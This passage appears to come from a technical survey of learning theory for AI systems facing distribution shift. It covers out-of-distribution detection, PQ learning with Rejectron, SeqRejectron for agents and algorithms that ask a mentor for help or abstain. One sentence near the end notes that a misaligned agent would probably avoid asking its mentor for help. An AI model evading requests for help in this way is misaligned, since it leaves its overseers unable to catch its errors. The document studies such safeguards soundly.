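In the case with a gap, every unfamiliar input is more than τ from every familiar one. The algorithm accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

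Filling that region can take a great deal of data. If it is a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 10τ, we can divide it into 10¹⁵ smaller cubes, each just small enough that an example anywhere inside covers all of it. We then need 10¹⁵ examples, one for each smaller cube. We need fewer if the familiar inputs occupy only a small part of the large cube, as images usually do.

The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. With τ = 100, the algorithm would flag the red junction from its raw colour. But if an encoder maps red and grey to the same representation, the gap between them is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

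*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the theory to a different measure of success, the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. It again finds that detection is learnable with a suitable H when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as there might be between handwritten digits and photographs. It leaves open whether detection is feasible when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones. CoinRun seems closer to this harder case, because moving the coin changes only a few pixels.

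Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a change that leaves the input the same, such as the swapped exits behind ordinary grey walls in the previous section.

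## Guarantees under arbitrary shift for systems that may abstain or ask for help

No rule can guarantee more than half of the available reward at the red junction, because the agent has to turn one way or the other. If it may also wait, or ask which exit leads to the bay, the two-environment argument no longer applies, and guarantees become possible even for test inputs that have nothing in common with the training data. They limit how often the system is wrong, but under a large shift they do not limit how often it declines to act.

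### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q, and outputs a classifier that may answer 0, answer 1 or abstain. P and Q can be any two distributions. However, the same labelling rule f must apply to both, and f must belong to a known class C with VC dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier must satisfy

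chance of abstaining on an input from P + chance of a wrong answer on an input from Q ≤ ε.

A classifier that always abstains makes no errors, so the definition must limit abstention. It places the limit on P, even though the classifier will be used on Q, because avoiding errors on Q can require abstaining on all of it. This happens if every test junction is red and C allows either turn there.

The learner needs the unlabelled test data as well as the option to abstain. Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval on a line and 0 elsewhere, and every training label is 0. The interval could then lie between any two neighbouring training points. A classifier that abstained wherever the label could be 1 would abstain on almost every new input, even those drawn from P. One that always answered 0 would be wrong every time if the test inputs all lay inside the interval.

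The learner can use the test inputs to see where such a concentration could be. It can abstain in any gap between training points that contains more than k test inputs, and answer 0 everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on the test set. The detectors in the previous section's impossibility results lacked this information because they trained only on familiar inputs.

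### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of bounded VC dimension:

1. It trains a classifier h from C on the labelled data. Since f is in C, h can fit these data perfectly.
2. It searches C for a classifier c that disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible while agreeing with h on every training input.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the algorithm abstains wherever they disagree and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

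Errors are rare because f is itself one of the candidates in step 2, since it agrees with h on all the training data. If h were wrong on more than ε of the test inputs that remain, f would disagree with h on all the inputs where h is wrong, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm does not need to identify which candidate is f.

The algorithm rarely abstains on inputs from P because it never abstains on a training input and its rule for abstaining is simple. Each round removes more than ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the rule combines only a few classifiers. If a rule this simple doesn't abstain on any of the n training inputs, it probably won't abstain on most new inputs from P.

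Suppose 20% of the test junctions are red and ε is 5%. C contains one rule that treats red as grey and another that treats it as blue, and both fit the training data. Whichever rule h follows, the other disagrees with it on 20% of the test inputs, so Rejectron abstains at every red junction. If only 1% of the test junctions were red, Rejectron could stop without excluding them and then be wrong at every one. The guarantee would still hold, since 1% is less than 5%, but it would not protect an agent that cannot recover from its first wrong turn.

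With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most ε* of P and is wrong on at most 2ε* of Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a million examples from each distribution, this gives at most 3.4% abstentions and 6.8% errors. Halving these figures takes roughly four times as much data, compared with twice as much when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test data.

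A similar guarantee holds if an adversary chooses the test inputs after inspecting h and the training data. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, the adversary found images that h misclassified and repeated them many times. A variant of Rejectron that selects inputs without using their labels mostly abstained on the adversary's images. When the test set mixed capitals with the lower-case letters used in training, the variant mostly abstained on the capitals.

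The main remaining assumption is that the labelling rule stays fixed. If someone swaps the exits behind unchanged grey walls, the correct labels change but the inputs don't, so nothing triggers Rejectron to abstain. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier in C has an error rate of η under both distributions, no method can reduce errors and abstentions below the order of √η, so an η of 1% could mean combined errors and abstentions of around 10%.

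### The price of abstaining

The abstention rate on the test distribution satisfies

abstentions on Q ≤ abstentions on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

If P and Q have disjoint supports, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. The system may then abstain on every test input, as it does when every test junction is red.

But abstention does not have to be total. Suppose C contains only threshold classifiers, and the training labels are 1 for inputs up to 0.4 and 0 for inputs from 0.6 to 1. Every threshold that fits these data labels an input of 2 as 0, so Rejectron answers there even though the input is far outside the training support. How often it abstains depends on how much the known class C rules out, and a class flexible enough to contain the true labelling function may rule out very little.

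Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on each abstention. A wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount α. Their method considers every classifier in C that fits the training data, works out the average cost on the test inputs if that classifier were correct, and chooses its abstentions to make the largest of these costs as small as possible. The expected cost is then at most

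α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

If α is 0.1 and 20% of the test inputs come from outside the training support, but the rest are distributed as in training, the first term is 2%. With d = 10 and a million examples, the second is 0.04%. In the worst case, the method does at least as well as a learner that could identify exactly which test inputs came from outside the training support, abstain on those and answer the rest, because that choice is among the ones the method compares. When the training and test supports are disjoint, the first term is α, the loss from abstaining every time.

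The second term shrinks as d/n instead of √(d/n) because the method minimises a single total loss on Q and does not have to satisfy a separate limit on P. The bound holds on average over possible samples, so the loss on a particular test set can exceed it.

### Finding the abstentions efficiently

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best classifier in C for any labelled data, even when many labels are wrong. This is computationally hard for many simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker subroutine, a reliable learner, is enough. A reliable learner must avoid nearly all errors of one kind, such as false alarms, and only then reduce errors of the other kind. Kalai and Kanade prove that any efficient method for reliable learning can be turned into one for PQ learning, and vice versa.

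Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains an ordinary classifier and splits all inputs by whether the classifier labels them 0 or 1. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a reliable learner to flag test inputs without flagging training inputs, and abstains on every input that learner flags.

To see why the division matters, suppose C contains only straight lines through the origin, training contains two opposite points u and −u, and the test set adds another opposite pair, v and −v. The training labels do not determine the labels of v and −v, so the classifier must abstain on them. But any line through the origin has v on one side and −v on the other, so no line separates the new pair from the old one. After the division, each part contains one old point and one new point, which a line can separate.

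The problem is equivalent to reliable learning, and Kalai and Kanade give evidence that it is harder than ordinary learning without noise but easier than learning with arbitrary noise. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives faster algorithms by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. These algorithms look for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than it should be under the training distribution. Where the polynomial's square is very large, nearly all the test inputs must come from outside the training distribution, so the algorithm can abstain there without rejecting many inputs from the training distribution.

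For linear classifiers with k input dimensions and no label noise, the running time is k to a power proportional to log(1/ε). With label noise, the exponent grows to about 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1, so the algorithm is efficient only in theory. The error bound then also depends on λ, the quantity from domain adaptation that we cannot estimate without test labels. The result also assumes a Gaussian distribution, which camera images do not follow.

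The same paper covers testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, in which the learner may reject the entire test set if it detects a shift. If there is no shift, it must accept the test set and classify it accurately. This suits a hospital that wants to know whether a model is fit for a new scanner, but one bad batch of images can make the learner reject thousands of good ones.

Earlier TDS algorithms compared averages of simple products of the input coordinates, and could reject a test set over a negligible shift. For example, if the square of a coordinate averages 1 in training, that average doubles when one test input in a million has a value of 1,000 there. The new algorithms remove such outliers first, so they accept shifts of up to about the size of the permitted error.

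### An agent that knows when to stop

One bad action by an agent changes everything it meets afterwards, so the agent has to abstain in time. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to an agent that copies an expert. The agent has m demonstrations from the training environment, which record the expert's states and actions, and n from the test environment, which record only the states. For example, a company might have full records from its own instrumented cars but only dashcam footage from a new city. The effects of actions may differ arbitrarily between the two environments.

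The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness:** it rarely stops in the training environment.
- **Soundness:** in the test environment, it incurs little more cost than the expert before it stops.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts from all the policies in a known class Π that match every recorded action of the expert. For simplicity, suppose these policies and the expert are deterministic. The agent follows one of the policies, called the base policy, and uses a few others as validators. It stops at the first state where any validator would act differently from the base policy.

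At the red junction, one policy that fits the training data turns right and another turns left. If the base policy turns right and a validator turns left, the agent stops before turning. Recordings from the test environment may show the expert passing a red junction and arriving at the bay, but not which way the expert turned.

If every policy that fits the data were a validator, the agent would never depart from the expert before stopping, but it might stop constantly. The algorithm therefore needs a small set of validators that usually makes the agent stop before it departs from the expert. Suppose a rival policy and K validators are all drawn at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the rival disagrees with the base policy strictly earlier than every validator is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. The minimax theorem of game theory then gives a single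 way of drawing validators for which this bound holds against every rival, including the unknown expert.

The recordings from the test environment are enough to check this because the base policy and the expert pass through the same states until their actions first differ.

Let η be the tolerance for late alarms, k the value of log₂(5/δ) rounded up, and |Π| the number of policies in the class. Define

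Z = (k⌈2/η⌉ + 1) ln |Π| + ln(5/δ),

where ⌈2/η⌉ means 2/η rounded up. If we ignore a small computational error, the main theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

chance of stopping in training ≤ Z/m

extra cost before stopping in the test environment ≤ C_max [η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n],

where C_max is the largest possible cost of an episode. A smaller η requires more validators, which increases Z and makes the agent stop more often.

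The bounds grow with the length of the episode only through C_max and the size of the class. Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would take about H² times as much data. Even so, with a million policies and δ = 0.05, a simplified version of the theorem requires about 2.1 million demonstrations of each kind to bring both bounds down to 10% (10% of C_max for the extra cost).

If policies choose actions at random, a single disagreement between them means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a budget. The bounds then shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labelled demonstrations, so halving them takes 16 times as many demonstrations.

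### SeqRejectron in practice

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version with 30 labelled demonstrations, far too few for the theorem to apply. When the agent stopped, the expert took over for the rest of the episode. The table shows how much of the gap in return between the base policy and the expert these handovers closed, and how often the agent stopped in the training environment.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Share of the gap closed | Stops in training |
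|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Mass 40% greater | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only in Pendulum. When the agent could stop in at most 5% of training episodes, SeqRejectron closed 99.8% of the gap there, while a random set of validators closed 73%. In the other four tasks, random validators did about as well as SeqRejectron. It mattered more that the validators could disagree at all. In BipedalWalker, near-copies of the base policy closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with it on the test recordings closed 51%.

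The method helped little when the agent's states still resembled those in training. In BipedalWalker, this was true of the later states after a single shove at the start of an episode, so the method closed none of the gap. In one version of Space Invaders, the agent called the expert so late that it did worse than if it had never stopped.

The soundness condition can hide this problem because it covers only what happens before the agent stops. A car that enters a bend too fast and then abstains has incurred little extra loss by that point. A second version of the guarantee covers the whole episode, but assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without loss.

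Both versions need recordings of the same expert in the test environment, and these recordings may not exist before deployment. The expert's policy must also belong to Π. If the best policy in Π differs from the expert in a fraction Δ of episodes, the bounds grow by order √Δ. As with PQ learning, nothing limits abstention in the test environment, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift can make the agent stop in nearly every episode.

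### Asking a mentor

A robot in a new building may have no recordings of it but may be able to ask someone for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, assuming no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is the product of the values of μ at those steps.

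Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's. Both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should approach zero as T grows.

The agent never observes μ. It can learn only from the mentor's policy π, through the assumption of local generalisation:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety, at input x, between the action the mentor would take at x and the action the mentor would take at x′. If the mentor turned right at one junction, then turning right at a very similar junction must be almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do there.

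Plaut and colleagues prove that, under local generalisation alone, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero, so the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certain not to. They divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the rest. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, so the safe action can switch without violating local generalisation.

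Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks at most 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 0.001%.

To exclude such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. With two actions, either of these conditions is enough:

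- The class has a finite VC dimension, and no region of inputs is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. The inputs can then be arbitrary.

At each step, the algorithm does the following:

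1. It draws a policy from the class, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far, and notes the action this policy proposes.
2. It finds the most similar earlier input on which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If even this input is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. On a small random share of steps it asks the mentor anyway, to learn which policies to favour.

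The random questions limit how often the agent differs from the mentor. The threshold limits the loss from each difference, since the agent takes an action on its own only if the mentor took the same action on a similar input. By local generalisation, this loss is at most L times the threshold. As T grows, the algorithm lowers the threshold so that the total loss from the agent's mistakes approaches zero.

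### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe by standing at the junction for ever. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 extension to MDPs shows that an improved version of the same algorithm both avoids catastrophe and earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without resets.

The agent never observes μ, so its behaviour does not depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation. In particular, we can pick any set of states and treat failing to reach it as the catastrophe. If the agent does almost as well as the mentor for every set, the two must visit states with nearly the same probabilities, and so earn nearly the same rewards.

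Regret is now the mentor's total reward over T steps minus the agent's, when each starts from the same distribution of states and goes its own way. An agent that fell into the pit at the start with a probability of 10% would lose about 10% of the mentor's reward for ever. A vanishing average regret therefore requires the chance of such an error to vanish as well. For states described by n numbers, both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

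T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Both bounds approach zero when divided by T, but very slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a tenfold reduction in the share of steps on which the agent asks a question requires a run 10⁴ times as long for n = 1 and 10²² times as long for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear". They suggest that an initial set of recordings could help, because their agent starts with no knowledge and has to explore the whole space by asking.

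Local generalisation is also a stronger assumption for MDPs, where it limits the total variation distance between the distributions over next states. When transitions are deterministic, that distance is 1 if the mentor's actions for the grey and blue junctions would lead to different places when taken from the same junction, so the two junctions must be at least 1/L apart. The assumption then amounts to requiring this gap between any two states that need actions with different outcomes.

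The agent needs exact distances to its earlier queries, but it does not need to know L or the encoding. If the distances come from an encoder that gives red and grey the same representation, the agent may turn right at the red junction without asking. The detectors that missed the moved coin in CoinRun show that practical measures of unfamiliarity can fall well short of what the theorem requires.

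The guarantee also measures regret relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would enter the pit, copying the mentor counts as zero regret. The mentor must answer before the agent acts and must follow one fixed policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover exits swapped behind unchanged walls unless the state description records the swap. The agent must ask for help whenever the algorithm requires it. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking, and proposes the approach as part of training rather than as a way to monitor such an agent.

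### Caution without a mentor

An agent with nobody to ask for help can still learn from its own results, provided it can also abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models an agent that sees an input x at each step and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent observes a noisy version of this reward only if it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

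The origin represents a fully familiar input, where committing has a positive reward. The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input x is. The reward for committing is Lipschitz with constant L, so it can fall by at most L per unit of distance.

Many standard algorithms try every action once, which can be disastrous. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, and very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average of ‖x‖ is infinite. An agent that always commits on the first step then has an infinite expected loss from that step alone.

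Caution cannot keep regret low if every input is far from the origin. Suppose an agent faces T inputs, all at distance T from the origin. Either committing always earns 1 (the good case), or it always earns 1 − LT (the bad case). If the agent ever commits, its first attempt loses LT − 1 in the bad case. If it always abstains, it is safe but earns nothing, so it misses a total reward of T in the good case. The two cases look the same until the agent commits, so in at least one of them its expected regret grows in proportion to T. The printed proof multiplies its lower bound by a probability that could be zero, but this factor is unnecessary.

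Liaw and Plaut, however, give an algorithm whose average regret approaches zero when inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It divides the space around the origin into small cells. In each cell within a certain radius, it commits until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. Beyond that radius, which grows with the planned number of steps, it always abstains.

This works because a fixed distribution produces few very distant inputs, and abstaining on each one forgoes a reward of at most 1. Inside a radius R, a single mistake causes a loss of less than LR. The agent does make mistakes while it learns, so the designer must be willing to accept losses of that size. As with the mentor, the amount of experience needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

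The Lipschitz assumption rules out a sudden drop in reward near familiar states. Suppose a robot that has learned to work on a table moves gradually towards the edge, where the reward for another step drops abruptly. As with the X-ray spots in the first section, the assumption can hold only if the robot's measure of distance already treats the edge as far from the states it knows.

Abstaining can be useful even without a formal guarantee. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and others (2025), who told 12 language models to quit a task if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. On 144 simulated tasks with software tools, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while average helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that asked for care without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.
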